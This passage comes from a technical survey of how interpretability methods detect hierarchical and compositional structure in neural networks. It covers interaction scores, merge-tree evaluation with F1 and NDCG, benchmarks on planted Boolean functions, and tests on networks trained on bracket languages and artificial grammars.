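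More tree-like encoders also handled new combinations of familiar words better. On COGS and GeoQuery, both the tree score and the match with correct grammar predicted this ability better than accuracy on ordinary test examples did. These correlations are across networks saved at different points in training, when many properties change together, so they don't show that tree-like computation caused the improvement.

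A negative result is also hard to interpret, as the two networks for y show. Units 1 and 3 in network A depend only on x1 and x2, while every hidden unit in network B also depends on x3 and x4. A test of context dependence on network B would therefore miss a composition that the derivative tests find.

### Word interactions in recurrent networks

Saphra and Lopez (2020), in *LSTMs Compose (and Learn) Bottom-Up*, studied a kind of recurrent network that reads one word at a time and has no tree built into it. They used contextual decomposition to estimate how much of the network's internal state h came from each group of words, and then calculated

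interdependence(A,B) = ‖h(A and B) − h(A) − h(B)‖ / ‖h(A and B)‖.

This resembles a pairwise interaction score, but it measures the size of an internal vector instead of a change in the output. *Word Interdependence Exposes How LSTMs Compose Representations* (2020), an earlier version of the study, gives the example "The chimney sweep has sick lungs". If the network first combines "chimney" with "sweep" and "sick" with "lungs", then "chimney" should depend little on "has".

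On English text, the interdependence between words generally fell as they became further apart in the grammatical tree. The pattern held when Saphra and Lopez compared only word pairs with the same distance in the sentence and the same broad type. However, the network could have followed some grammatical links without computing a complete tree.

They also tested whether networks use short phrases to learn longer patterns. In artificial text, one symbol always predicted another a fixed number of places later, as "either" predicts "or". In some training sets, the words between them formed phrases that also appeared often elsewhere. Networks trained on these sets learned the rule faster, but then failed to predict the second symbol when the phrase in between was new.

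The network could also learn faster with familiar phrases because unfamiliar ones produce large prediction errors, which can drown out the training signal from the long-range rule. Saphra and Lopez therefore also measured the interdependence between the first symbol and the phrase. It was much higher when the phrase was familiar, and it increased during training. They conclude that the network builds the long pattern on top of the short one.

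But learning from smaller parts can produce a rule that depends on those exact parts. This differs from the composition in g(h(x1,x2), x3), where the phrase affects the output only through a summary, h(x1,x2). A network that recorded only that a phrase had ended would also have worked with new phrases.

### Testing the summary

If a network computes h(x1,x2) as a sub-function, the value of h should not change when other inputs change, and later calculations should respond to x1 and x2 only through h. Tree projections test only the first condition. *Scaling Laws and Representation Learning in Simple Hierarchical Languages* (2025) tests the second on text from an artificial grammar, in which each hidden symbol generates a group of words. As training progressed, a transformer's final representation became more sensitive to changes in the hidden symbol, and eventually it hardly changed when the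 same symbol generated different words. Convolutional networks behaved similarly.

This is better evidence that a network summarises a group, but it requires knowing the hidden symbol. It also does not show that the network uses the summary to produce its output, and neither do the probes of Zhou, Dovrolis and Mussmann.

Some apparent hierarchy may come from a network's design rather than its training. *What's in a Tree?* (2026) studies language models whose connections form a tree, so that each end node covers a particular stretch of text. In models with shortcuts that carry values past some layers, a simple probe could recover the words in each stretch even before training. Without the shortcuts, untrained models lost words that had passed through more than a few joins. Running the same test on an untrained copy of a network separates what the network learned from what its connections imposed.

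## Checking a method on functions of known structure

The correct hierarchy for a trained network is usually unknown, so an analyst cannot tell from a method's output alone whether it has worked. The analyst can instead test the method on functions built with a known hierarchy and on functions without one. The method passes if it recovers the known hierarchy and reports nothing similar for the functions that lack it.

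### The procedure

1. Write down a function for which the claim is true and a similar one for which it is false. For merge trees, f = (x1 AND x2) OR (x3 AND x4) has the groups {1,2} and {3,4}, while an additive function and a four-way AND have no correct groups.
2. Work out the right answer for the chosen score, input and baseline before running the method. For example, f is a composition but its Harsanyi effects are not nested, so a method that reports nested Harsanyi effects for f has made an error.
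3. Run the method on the formula itself.
4. Generate data from the formula, train several networks on it with different random seeds, and check their accuracy on new data. Then run the method on each network.
5. Do the same for the functions without the structure, and compare all the results with those of a trivial method, such as drawing trees at random.

Every error at step 3 comes from the method, but an error at step 4 can also mean that the network learned something other than the formula. If there are few features, the analyst can tell which happened by running the network on every masked version of the input and calculating its interactions exactly. With eight features, this takes 256 runs. The method's error is the difference between its answer and these exact values, and any difference between the exact values and the formula comes from training.

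### Why a good fit is not enough

A network can match its training data perfectly and still have different interactions from the formula behind the data. Suppose the data for f contain every combination of the four inputs except x1 = x2 = 1 with x3 = x4 = 0, and the network outputs 0 for the missing combination. It is right on the other 15, so a test set with the same gap would show no errors. For the all-ones input with a baseline of zeros, the non-zero Harsanyi effects are:

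| Group | Formula | Network |
|---|---|---|
| {1,2} | +1 | 0 |
| {3,4} | +1 | +1 |
| {1,2,3} | 0 | +1 |
| {1,2,4} | 0 | +1 |
| {1,2,3,4} | −1 | −2 |

A single wrong output from the network removes a real pairwise interaction and adds two three-way interactions. A method that reports these three-way interactions describes the network correctly but not f. Ordinary test data cannot reveal the error because they lack the input combination where it occurs. Masking every feature except 1 and 2 produces that combination, so the analyst should also compare the network with f on masked inputs.

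### A benchmark at both levels

In August 2026, Oh published a benchmark that runs the same methods on formulas and on models fitted to them. It has eight scenarios, each with eight inputs between 0 and 1:

| Scenario | Function |
|---|---|
| Additive | A weighted sum of x1 to x4 |
| Pair | x1 + x2 + 5x3x4 |
| Suppressor | 2x1 − 5x1x2 + x3 |
| Two pairs | 3x1x2 − 3x3x4 + x5 |
| Exclusive-or | x1 XOR x2, plus 0.5x3 |
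| Three-way | 10x1x2x3 |
| Conditional | 4x1x2 if x5 is above 0.5, otherwise x1 |
| Correlated | The pair function, with x1 and x3 correlated |

For each scenario, Oh generated 3,000 training examples with a little noise and fitted a random forest, a set of boosted trees (XGBoost) and a small neural network. The main measure was precision at k, the share of true pairs among the k pairs that a method ranks highest, where k is the number of interacting pairs in the formula. The additive scenario has no interacting pairs, so Oh used it as a negative control and recorded the largest interaction that each method estimated, as a fraction of the standard deviation of the model's output.

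| Model | Precision of k-SII on single predictions | Precision of H² over the whole function | Largest false k-SII score in the additive scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formula | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Random forest | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.04 |
| Boosted trees | 0.94 | 0.54 | 0.04 |
| Neural network | 0.95 | 0.15 | 0.01 |

k-SII is the adjusted version of the Shapley interaction index, and H² is Friedman and Popescu's statistic. Both scored perfectly on the formulas, so testing only on formulas would have shown no difference between them. On the neural network, H² did little better than guessing, which would score about 0.04 to 0.11 depending on the scenario.

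When Oh averaged the k-SII scores over predictions, the true pairs ranked first in every scenario on the same networks, so the networks had not simply learned the wrong interactions. A more likely cause is that H² measures an interaction as a share of the variance in two inputs' joint effect, and that variance is close to zero if the output hardly depends on either input. Every scenario includes at least three inputs that the formula ignores. A fitted network may respond to them very slightly, and H² can then be large even though the interaction is tiny. Ranking pairs by the size of the interaction instead of its share should avoid this.

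In the correlated scenario, Oh's own method was perfect on the formula when it filled in missing features with conditional draws. But on the random forest, its precision with these draws was 0.79, lower than with independent draws.

Oh also planted different kinds of interaction. An OR with both inputs on can have the same pairwise score as an AND with only one on, so on fitted models, rules that used only a feature's own score and its pair score never distinguished the two. Oh's method also measures what the remaining features do without the feature being scored, and it labelled about 75% of both kinds correctly.

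### Scoring a tree

To score a recovered tree, the analyst lists its groups and those of the reference tree, leaving out single features and the full set. Recall is the share of reference groups that the method found, and precision is the share of recovered groups that are in the reference. Unlabelled F1 combines them:

F1 = 100 × 2 × matches / (recovered groups + reference groups)

For (x1 AND x2 AND x3) OR (x4 AND x5), the reference groups are {1,2,3} and {4,5}. If a method returns a binary tree with the groups {1,2}, {1,2,3} and {4,5}, two of its three groups match, so precision is 67%, recall is 100% and F1 is 80 out of 100. A tree with {1,2}, {4,5} and {3,4,5} has only one match, so its recall is 50% and its F1 is 40. Counting the full set as a group would raise the F1 scores to 86 and 57, because every tree contains it. Published scores are comparable only if they treat the full set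 the same way.

The first tree's score of 80 is the highest possible here. A binary tree has to split the three-way AND somewhere, and the extra group {1,2} counts as an error even though it isn't a real mistake. A binary tree over n features always has n − 2 groups besides the single features and the full set, regardless of how many the function has.

### The 2,048-function experiment

Zhang and colleagues tested their interaction trees on 2,048 Boolean functions of 11 inputs. Half of the functions use AND within groups of inputs and OR between the groups, as f does. The other half swap the two operations, as in g = (x1 OR x2) AND (x3 OR x4). They ran the methods directly on the formulas, without training any networks, so the experiment covers only step 3 of the procedure.

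Eleven inputs in a fixed order can be cut into runs of neighbours in 1,024 ways, since each of the ten gaps can have a cut or not. Each half also has 1,024 functions. The published scores for left-branching trees, which add one input at a time from the left, are exactly what a design with one function for each way of cutting would give if the full set does not count.

On this reading, a function with m true groups allows an F1 of at most 100 × 2m/(9 + m), because a binary tree over 11 inputs has nine groups. This maximum is 20 for one group and 71 for five, the largest number that fits, and it averages 46.0 over all the functions. The best average recall is 99.8% instead of 100%, because a plain AND or OR of all 11 inputs has no groups to find and its recall counts as zero.

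| Method | F1, ORs of ANDs | F1, ANDs of ORs | Average F1 | Average recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best possible binary tree | 46.0 | 46.0 | 46.0 | 99.8 |
| Interaction trees | 45.0 | 45.6 | 45.3 | 97.8 |
| SHAP interactions, ranked by magnitude | 29.8 | 29.7 | 29.8 | 61.3 |
| SHAP interactions, ranked with their sign | 46.0 | 0 | 23.0 | 49.9 |
| HEDGE | 46.0 | 0 | 23.0 | 49.9 |
| Random trees | – | – | 13.2 | 27.8 |
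| Left-branching or right-branching trees | – | – | 8.4 | 18.1 |

An F1 of 45.3 out of 100 is 98% of the highest score any binary tree could achieve. With random trees as the baseline, ranking SHAP interactions by magnitude covered about half of the distance to that maximum, and the interaction trees covered nearly all of it.

HEDGE and the signed ranking matched the best possible tree on ORs of ANDs but scored zero on ANDs of ORs, where members of the same group interact negatively, as they do in g.

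Ignoring the sign fixes the problem for f and g, but not for functions with groups of unequal size. For x1 OR (x2 AND x3 AND x4), with all inputs at 1 and baselines of 0, the Shapley interaction index is +1/6 for features 2 and 3, which are in the same group, and −1/3 for features 1 and 2, which are not. Ranking pairs by magnitude therefore joins features 1 and 2 and splits the true group.

The interaction tree avoids this error because it divides each interaction by a total that includes what the two features contribute by themselves. Feature 1 can turn the output on alone and has a Shapley value of 3/4, which lowers the ratio for features 1 and 2 to 1/4. The ratio for 2 and 3 is 1/5. The ratio for 3 and 4 is the highest, at 1/3, partly because feature 4 has a neighbour on only one side. The algorithm therefore joins 3 and 4 first and then adds 2.

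### Choosing a measure

F1 is suited to comparing a recovered tree with a reference. If the reference has nodes with more than two branches and the method can only build binary trees, recall is more informative, along with the best F1 a binary tree could reach. Tree distance counts the groups that appear in one tree but not the other. In the five-input example, it is 1 for the first tree and 3 for the second. Tree distance treats the two trees being compared alike, so it is useful when neither is the reference, such as when they come from networks trained with different random seeds.

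Ranking scores are better for methods that return a list of interactions and no tree. Precision at k treats all true interactions as equally important. Another common score, NDCG (normalised discounted cumulative gain), gives more credit for ranking the strongest ones first. It divides each interaction's true strength by log₂(rank + 1), adds up the results, and divides the total by the total for a perfect ranking. NDCG values tend to be high, so they need to be compared with the score of a random ranking. For example, if three pairs have strengths of 4, 2 and 1, ranking them in exactly the wrong order still gives 0.74.

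Under an exact-recovery criterion, any error counts as failure. This makes sense when only one answer is right and a partial answer is of little use, as in recovering a formula from noiseless data. It is too strict for computation graphs, because different graphs can represent the same function.

### Newer test beds

In *ORACLE*, Kim, Choi and colleagues (2025) explain a network by fitting a formula that contains only effects of single features and pairs. In one test, a factorial benchmark, each of five inputs is −1 or 1, and the planted function is a weighted sum of the inputs and their pairwise products. They trained two small networks on this function and compared ORACLE with five ways of estimating Shapley-type interactions. ORACLE scored an NDCG of 1.00 for ranking the top five pairs, while the others scored between 0.87 and 0.9996.

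Kim and colleagues call this setting ORACLE's home ground, since ORACLE's formula has the same form as the planted function. The scoring also favours ORACLE, because they compared the methods with the functional ANOVA effects of the trained network, which ORACLE estimates, rather than with the planted weights. Even so, the best competitor scored almost the same as ORACLE, and the confidence intervals of all five competitors reached 1.00.

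ORACLE had a larger lead on measurements of aircraft wing noise, scoring 0.91 against 0.67 to 0.80 for its competitors. However, the true structure is unknown there, and the reference is again the network's own ANOVA effects. The result also depended on how finely ORACLE divided each input. Its NDCG was 0.98 with five intervals per input and 0.85 with nine, a larger difference than its lead over the best competitor.

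Another measure was whether each method found the part of the input space where an interaction is strongest. On the factorial benchmark, ORACLE scored 0 and the other methods scored between 0.03 and 0.15. The planted function has no strongest region, because the product of two inputs that are each −1 or 1 has the same magnitude at all four combinations. Kim and colleagues instead explain the result by saying that the true interactions are concentrated at a few points.

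CSFRBench, which Zhou and colleagues released in October 2026, uses functions whose full computation graph is known. In the main settings, each function combines eight inputs through smaller functions of two values each. Some of the graphs are balanced trees, some reuse intermediate values, and one consists of four separate pairs. Networks train only on inputs and noisy outputs, while the designers keep the graph and its intermediate values for later tests. As a negative control, the benchmark includes a single function of all eight inputs that is not built from smaller functions.

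Zhou and colleagues also used a positive control, networks whose connections follow the planted graph. When they altered the lowest-level intermediate values in the first hidden layer of these networks, the outputs matched the formula's response with an R² of 0.55 to 0.63, compared with 0.33 to 0.41 for ordinary networks. Since even the control networks fell well short of a perfect score of 1, much of the ordinary networks' shortfall isn't evidence that they lacked the planted structure.

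Zhou and colleagues built the benchmark to evaluate LeWi, a training method that gives every unit a position and connects only units that are close together. To compare LeWi's connections with the planted graph, they grouped nearby units into modules, used probes to match the modules to intermediate values, and counted how many links agreed. The F1 for links was between 0.48 and 0.78 out of 1, on average more than three times that of untrained or randomised networks. Without the links that start at the inputs, the F1 was between 0.35 and 0.61. Because the matching step uses the true intermediate values, these scores do not show that the procedure could discover an unknown graph.

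In *Critical Percolation as a Synthetic Data Model for Interpretability*, Brill and Ingebretsen Carlson (2026) generate data with a built-in hierarchy that groups data points, as "bird" groups sparrows and gulls, rather than input features. The points form clusters that grow by merging two at a time. Each merge creates a hidden variable shared by all the points in the new cluster, and a point's target value is the scaled sum of all the hidden variables that apply to it. Brill and Ingebretsen Carlson state that their model leaves out composition among features.

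Probes recovered the hidden variables more accurately from a trained network than from the raw inputs. Probe accuracy was about the same throughout the network, so there was no sign that the network built up the hierarchy layer by layer. The hierarchy may not have been necessary for good predictions, since for data with a single cluster, copying the target of the nearest other point gave an R² of 0.94, the same as the network's.

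| Test bed | What the method runs on | Claim it can test |
|---|---|---|
| The 2,048 functions of Zhang and colleagues | Formulas | Merge trees, and composition of the function |
| The eight scenarios of Oh | Formulas and fitted models | None in full, but it checks the pair scores that many merge trees use |
| The factorial benchmark of Kim and colleagues | Trained networks | None in full, but it checks pair scores |
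| CSFRBench | Trained networks | Composition, including intermediate values |
| Percolation data | Trained networks | None of the three directly |

None of these functions was designed to test nested interactions. The closest are the two artificial functions Butler and colleagues used for ProxySPEX, one with nested Fourier coefficients and one without. Patil and colleagues' Boolean tasks also test composition, and artificial grammars can be used to generate text with a known tree structure.

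### How a benchmark can flatter a method

In the 2,048 functions, the true groups appear to consist of neighbouring inputs, so a method that joins only neighbours is not hurt by that restriction. Repeating the test with the inputs in a different order would remove this advantage.

Testing on only one kind of function can change which method scores best. On ORs of ANDs alone, HEDGE and the signed ranking would have beaten the interaction trees by 46.0 to 45.0. Each planted function is worth testing alongside the version with AND and OR exchanged.

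The inputs are independent in the factorial benchmark, in CSFRBench and in seven of Oh's eight scenarios. A network trained on such data is unlikely to use one feature as a proxy for another, and masking rarely produces inputs unlike the training data. Both problems are more likely with real data.

A baseline can also match the formula too well. If 0 means "off" in the formula and the baseline is 0, masking a feature switches it off exactly, but a mask token in a language model is not guaranteed to do this. The test should therefore include a baseline that does not always mean "off". The match is even closer when the planted function has the same form as the explanation, as in ORACLE's factorial benchmark.

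A benchmark in which every function has groups cannot show that a method reports groups where there are none. Zhang and colleagues' experiment includes two kinds of function without groups, but every tree scores zero on them, so they cannot show this either. A negative control needs a measure on which right answers score better than wrong ones, such as the size of the largest false interaction in Oh's additive scenario.

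The methods chosen for comparison also matter. Oh (2026), in *Beyond feature attribution*, tested a similar method on five planted functions, using only random forests, and compared it mainly with SHAP and LIME. In their standard form, SHAP and LIME give one score per feature, so finding more interactions than they do is easy. The August benchmark is a harder test because it includes k-SII, which scores interactions.

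Designers can tune a method on the same functions they use to evaluate it. Zhou and colleagues avoided this by choosing their settings on separate development functions and generating the final test functions only after fixing the methods, search ranges and statistical analysis.

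## Checking a method on networks trained on a known grammar

Researchers train networks on strings from an artificial grammar to test a method on groups that change from one string to the next, as they do between sentences in language. The grammar's rules determine which symbols belong together in each string, whereas in a planted function such as f = (x1 AND x2) OR (x3 AND x4), the same inputs belong together every time.

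A context-free grammar is a set of rules for replacing single symbols, whatever their neighbours are. In a probabilistic grammar, the choice among rules is random. The Dyck language, a common test case, contains all strings of properly nested brackets. With two types of bracket, its grammar starts from the symbol S and has four rules: S becomes ( S ), [ S ], S S or nothing. Applying the first rule, then the second, then the last gives ( [ ] ). The string ( [ ) ] is not in the language, because the round pair closes before the square pair that opened inside it.

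### The test

Jumelet and Zuidema used such grammars to compare methods for scoring pairs of features:

1. Generate strings from a grammar.
2. Make negative examples by corrupting well-formed strings as little as possible. For brackets, this means changing one bracket to any other.
3. Train a small network to separate the two kinds of string, until it makes no errors on the training strings or on the 20% held out.
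4. Score every pair of symbols in a string and check whether the pairs that the grammar links score highest.

They reason that a network that makes no errors must have learned the grammar's rules, so a faithful method should give linked symbols high scores. Their main results come from a one-layer LSTM (a type of recurrent network) with 20 hidden units. They observed similar results with transformers.

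The tests used three languages. In the identity-rule language, the first two symbols are the same and the rest are random, so only the first two are linked. In the Dyck language, each opening bracket is linked to the bracket that closes it. In the palindrome language, the second half mirrors the first in a different alphabet, as in abBA, and each symbol is linked to its mirror image.

The measure is the Average Relative Rank. For a string of N symbols, the scores form a matrix with N rows and N columns. In each row, the entries get ranks from 0 for the lowest to N − 1 for the highest, and the rank of the linked symbol is divided by N − 1. The measure is the average of these values. For example, suppose the row for the first bracket of ( [ ] ) is:

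| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bracket | ( | [ | ] | ( | ) | ) |
| Score with bracket 1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Rank | 0 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 5 | 4 |

The first bracket's partner is in position 6 and has rank 4, so this row contributes 4/5 = 0.8. Random scores give an average result of about 0.5. On long strings, a near miss lowers the result only slightly. If the partner had the second-highest score in every row of a 20-symbol string, the result would still be 18/19, or about 0.95.

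### Results on the three languages

Jumelet and Zuidema tested the Shapley interaction index, Shapley-Taylor, Integrated Hessians, group ablation and Archipelago, each with several baselines. Group ablation measures how far the output falls when two symbols are removed together. Archipelago sorts features into groups, then scores a group by keeping only its members and comparing the output with that of the baseline alone.

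On the identity rule, the baseline often mattered more than the method:

| Method | Zeros | Well-formed strings | Corrupted strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group ablation | 0.49 | 1.00 | 0.53 |
| Archipelago | 0.30 | 0.24 | 1.00 |
| Shapley interaction index | 0.70 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Shapley-Taylor | 0.83 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Integrated Hessians | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.31 |

In the last two columns, the baseline is a whole string, and the scores are averages over many such strings. Archipelago's results follow from its formula, because restoring the two original symbols repairs a corrupted baseline string but cannot improve the output when the baseline is already well-formed. The plain second derivative, which needs no baseline, scored 0.93.

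For brackets, Jumelet and Zuidema added a baseline that swaps the bracket types, so that ( becomes [ and ) becomes ]:

| Method | Zeros | Swapped types | Well-formed strings | Independent draws | Conditional draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group ablation | 0.684 | 1.000 | 0.916 | 0.938 | 0.956 |
| Shapley interaction index | 0.555 | 1.000 | 0.921 | 0.923 | 0.989 |
| Shapley-Taylor | 0.583 | 0.999 | 0.876 | 0.952 | 0.991 |
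| Integrated Hessians | 0.591 | 0.837 | 0.723 | – | – |
| Archipelago | 0.466 | 0.528 | 0.250 | – | – |

The independent draws here take all the missing brackets from a single training string. Drawing each bracket separately lowered the scores of all three methods to between 0.82 and 0.91. The plain second derivative scored 0.413, below chance, although it had done well on the identity rule.

The swap works because replacing one bracket makes the string invalid, and replacing its partner as well makes it valid again. The published formula for group ablation subtracts the output without the two symbols from the original output, so a matched pair should score close to zero and every other pair close to one. The partner would then rank last, so the perfect result presumably comes from ranking the pairs in the opposite order.

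On palindromes, the baseline of zeros again did badly, with group ablation and the two Shapley-based indices scoring 0.45 to 0.47. The same three methods scored between 0.999 and 1.000 with well-formed strings as baselines, and 1.000 with independent draws taken together. No baseline was best for all three languages.

### Links between pairs and whole trees

A method with a perfect Average Relative Rank finds each bracket's partner, but it may not recover the tree. The strings `( [ ] )` and `( ) [ ]` have different structures, since one pair is inside the other only in the first string. Swapping types never changes which brackets open and which close, so a masked version of either string is well-formed exactly when the two brackets in each pair have the same type. The two strings therefore have the same value function and the same interaction scores once their positions are matched up.

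A reader can work out the nesting from the positions of the partners, but the scores contain no information about it. Testing the hierarchy itself would require scores for larger groups and a grammar in which the pairs alone do not determine the tree. Jumelet and Zuidema list the restriction to pairs as a limitation.

### From brackets to English

Jumelet and Zuidema then applied the methods to RoBERTa, a transformer language model, after training it further to judge whether English sentences are acceptable. The data came from CoLA, a collection of acceptable and unacceptable sentences. They used sentences of up to 14 words so that they could calculate the Shapley-based indices exactly. Their reference was each sentence's dependency tree, in which every word except the root is linked to a parent word. In "I mixed the sugar", for example, the parent of "sugar" is "mixed".

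| Method | Zeros | Padding token | Words drawn separately | Words drawn together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group ablation | 0.702 | 0.757 | 0.518 | 0.491 |
| Shapley interaction index | 0.746 | 0.668 | 0.714 | 0.696 |
| Shapley-Taylor | 0.741 | 0.708 | 0.704 | 0.658 |
| Integrated Hessians | 0.577 | 0.516 | – | – |

A baseline of zeros was among the worst on brackets but among the best here. Group ablation with words drawn together fell from 0.938 on brackets to chance level. Jumelet and Zuidema offer two possible explanations. Success on small languages may not predict success on natural language, or RoBERTa may rely on dependency links less than they expected. They call the difficulty of carrying results over from small tests to large models the "Attribution Generalisation problem" and consider it unsolved.

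The results cannot separate the two explanations, because nobody knows which links RoBERTa uses. Scores above 0.5 are also weaker evidence of grammar than they seem, because parents are often close to their children in the sentence, and a method that gave nearby words higher scores might beat chance too. Comparing the results with a ranking by distance would show how much they depend on grammar. The scores correlated only weakly (0.14) with the model's prediction of whether the sentence was acceptable.

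### Whether perfect accuracy reveals the rule

The tests on small languages assume that a network can reach perfect accuracy only by using the grammar's rules. This is close to certain for the identity rule, because three symbols form nine possible opening pairs, and a network that classifies all nine correctly has to compare the two symbols.

A network could reach 100% on the bracket task by only counting brackets. A well-formed string has as many ( as ) and as many [ as ], and changing one bracket to any other always makes the counts in at least one of these pairs unequal. The negative examples never include strings such as ( [ ) ], which have the right counts but the wrong nesting. Counting would also solve the palindrome task if each corrupted string differs from a palindrome in one symbol.

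The interaction scores provide some evidence that the LSTM did more than count. In ( ), a counting network treats the two closing brackets alike, so their scores with the first bracket would be equal and the true partner would not rank higher. The results of 1.000 with swapped types are hard to explain by counting alone. However, this argument uses the methods under test to check the network. Running the network on strings such as ( [ ) ] would be a more direct check.

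Other networks do learn to count. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, trained 270 small transformers on strings with one type of bracket. Every training string was either properly nested or had unequal counts, so both rules fitted the data perfectly. All the networks reached at least 99% accuracy on new strings of the same kind. Li and colleagues then tested them on 1,000 strings with equal counts but wrong nesting:

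- 66 networks accepted every string, as a pure counting rule would.
- 18 accepted the strings that began with an opening bracket and rejected the rest.
- 28 rejected at least 90% of the strings, including three that rejected all of them.
- The others fell somewhere in between.

Every LSTM trained on the same task rejected more than 60% of these strings. This makes counting less likely in Jumelet and Zuidema's main experiment, but their observation that transformers gave similar results needs the extra check.

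Li and colleagues also looked for signs of the nesting rule inside the transformers, using only strings like those in training. Some attention heads, the parts of a transformer that control which positions exchange information, reliably separated the positions where more brackets had closed than opened. Among the networks with two or three layers, 96% of those with such a head rejected most of the wrongly nested strings. Yet when Li and colleagues replaced the attention with a uniform average, networks with the most common type of these heads rejected more of those strings. An internal pattern can therefore predict which rule a network follows even if the pattern works against that rule.

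The choice of training strings influences which rule a network learns. Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, estimated how each training string affects the two solutions. The most influential strings were almost nested or had almost equal counts. Giving these strings more or less weight changed the proportion of networks that learned each rule, even though both rules still fitted all the data.

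A test can rule out counting by including negative examples with equal counts, which more varied corruption makes possible. *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2017) makes up to nine edits to a string, and *Training Neural Networks as Recognizers of Formal Languages* (2024) sets no limit on the number of edits.

### Short strings and equivalent algorithms

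A network trained on varied corruptions may still not learn the intended rule. Weiss and colleagues trained a recurrent network to 100% accuracy on about 44,600 strings of letters and round brackets. They extracted a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states, by having the network classify chosen strings and revising the automaton whenever its classification differed from the network's. This quickly turned up an unbalanced string that the network accepted, while a random search found none. Another network correctly classified all 40,000 training strings and 2,000 test strings as valid or invalid email addresses, but accepted "25.net", which has no @ sign.

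Limited length is another problem. Jumelet and Zuidema's bracket strings had at most 20 symbols and a maximum depth of four. To check nesting to that depth, a network needs to distinguish only 31 sequences of open brackets (one with nothing open, then 2, 4, 8 and 16 at depths one to four). It could learn these as separate cases and fail at depth five, but its interactions on short strings would be the same as those of a network with a general rule.

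Even networks that agree on strings of every length can work differently inside. In *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2023) studied two-layer transformers that predict the next bracket. A matched pair should have no effect on what comes next, so its two brackets have to cancel out in the second layer. Wen and colleagues proved that, under simplifying assumptions, this cancellation is the main requirement for optimal prediction, and that many attention patterns satisfy it, including a uniform one. The attention patterns in the networks they trained also varied widely, and most did not focus on the last unmatched opening bracket, unlike the textbook algorithm.

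As with the two networks for (x1x2 + x3x4)², interaction scores calculated from outputs cannot reveal which of these algorithms a network uses.

### Looking for the planted tree inside a network

Three studies looked in the internal values of trained networks for the tree structure that a known grammar had given the training data. They show what a network can contain, but not whether a scoring method would find it, because none of them calculated interaction scores.

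**Context-free grammars.** Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, designed grammars with seven levels. In the hardest ones, each level has three symbols, and each rule replaces a symbol with two or three symbols from the next level down. Strings can have up to 729 symbols. Short stretches of a string are ambiguous, so finding its parse tree generally requires dynamic programming, which finds the possible phrases in short stretches and combines them into longer ones.

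They trained GPT-2, a 12-layer transformer, to predict the next symbol, without ever showing it the trees. They then used linear probes on its last layer to predict which higher-level symbols had generated each position. On the hardest grammar, the accuracies were:

| Network | Lowest hidden level | Middle hidden level | Level just below the root |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 100% | 94.3% | 85.9% |
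| GPT-2 with relative positions | 100% | 94.8% | 93.5% |
| GPT-2 with fixed, uniform attention | 100% | 95.8% | 93.5% |
| DeBERTa, trained to fill in masked symbols | 100% | 96.3% | 77.5% |
| GPT-2 with random weights | 71.3% | 44.6% | 68.6% |

The trained networks scored much higher than the random one, which is good evidence that they learned the hidden symbols. The GPT models mostly stored the information about a phrase at or next to its last symbol, where a network reading from left to right first has the whole phrase.

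After removing the average effect of distance, Allen-Zhu and Li also found that positions at the ends of phrases put extra attention on the nearest ends of other phrases. They interpret this as a sign of dynamic programming, which also joins neighbouring phrases. But the network with uniform attention cannot direct its attention to phrase boundaries, and its hidden symbols were just as easy to recover. Attention to boundaries is therefore not needed to represent the tree. The probes do not show that the network uses the symbols they recover.

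The random hierarchy model in *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data* (Cagnetta, Petrini and colleagues, 2023) generates inputs from a class label. The label produces a short group of high-level features, each of these produces a group of lower-level features, and so on for L levels. Each feature can produce any of m alternative groups, called synonyms, and no two features share a group. The rules are chosen at random, but the shape of the tree is fixed.

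To find out whether a network has learned the groups, Cagnetta and colleagues replace them with synonyms and measure how much each layer changes:

S(k,l) = average ‖f_k(x) − f_k(x with level-l synonyms)‖² / average ‖f_k(x) − f_k(y)‖²

Here f_k(x) is the set of activations in layer k, and x and y are two random inputs. A value of 0 means that the layer responds only to what the group stands for and not to which synonym appears. Composition places this same condition on a summary h(x1,x2).

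In convolutional networks with L + 1 layers, sensitivity to synonyms at level l disappeared from layer l + 1 onward. The final output of an accurate network must be insensitive to synonyms, because they do not change the label, but this result also shows that sensitivity to each level of the tree disappears at a different layer. The same networks stayed sensitive when trained on too little data, so the invariance comes from training and not just from the network's design.

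The number of examples needed was about n_c × m^L, where n_c is the number of classes, m is the number of synonyms and L is the number of levels. With eight classes, eight synonyms and three levels of paired features, this is 4,096 of the 16.8 million possible inputs. Networks with only two layers needed a substantial fraction of all possible inputs.

Cagnetta and colleagues explain the difference by correlations between small groups and labels. Within each class, synonyms are as common as one another, while groups with different meanings usually differ in frequency, so a network with enough data can identify synonyms from their frequencies. As a control, they chose rules that made every group equally common in all classes. Deep networks then did little better than guessing, even when trained on more than 90% of the possible inputs. A planted tree is therefore not enough for learning if its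 small groups are uncorrelated with the label. *Deep networks learn to parse uniform-depth context-free languages from local statistics* (2026) extends this work to parsing.

**Filtered trees.** In *How Transformers Learn Structured Data*, Garnier-Brun, Mézard and colleagues (2024) generate strings of 16 symbols from a binary tree with four levels. They can remove the upper part of the hierarchy and keep the rest. To filter at level k, they draw the 2^k symbols at that level independently given the root, each with the same probabilities as in the full tree. At k = 2, for example, the string has four blocks of four symbols. Symbols within a block are still related through their part of the tree, but the blocks are related only through the root.

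Because the tree is fixed and the probabilities are known, an algorithm called belief propagation can calculate the exact probability of every hidden or missing symbol. Garnier-Brun and colleagues compared these probabilities with the outputs of transformers trained either to identify the root or to fill in a masked symbol. With enough data, the transformers closely matched the exact probabilities as well as the most likely answers.

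They also tested the transformers on strings with a different amount of filtering from the training data. The transformers' accuracy then matched that of belief propagation that assumed the training data's amount of filtering, which was wrong for the new strings. This partly solves the problem with perfect accuracy, which is that many rules can give the same correct answers. Far fewer rules also lose the same amount of accuracy when their assumptions fail. On completely random strings, the transformers' probabilities still agreed with those from belief propagation, though less closely.

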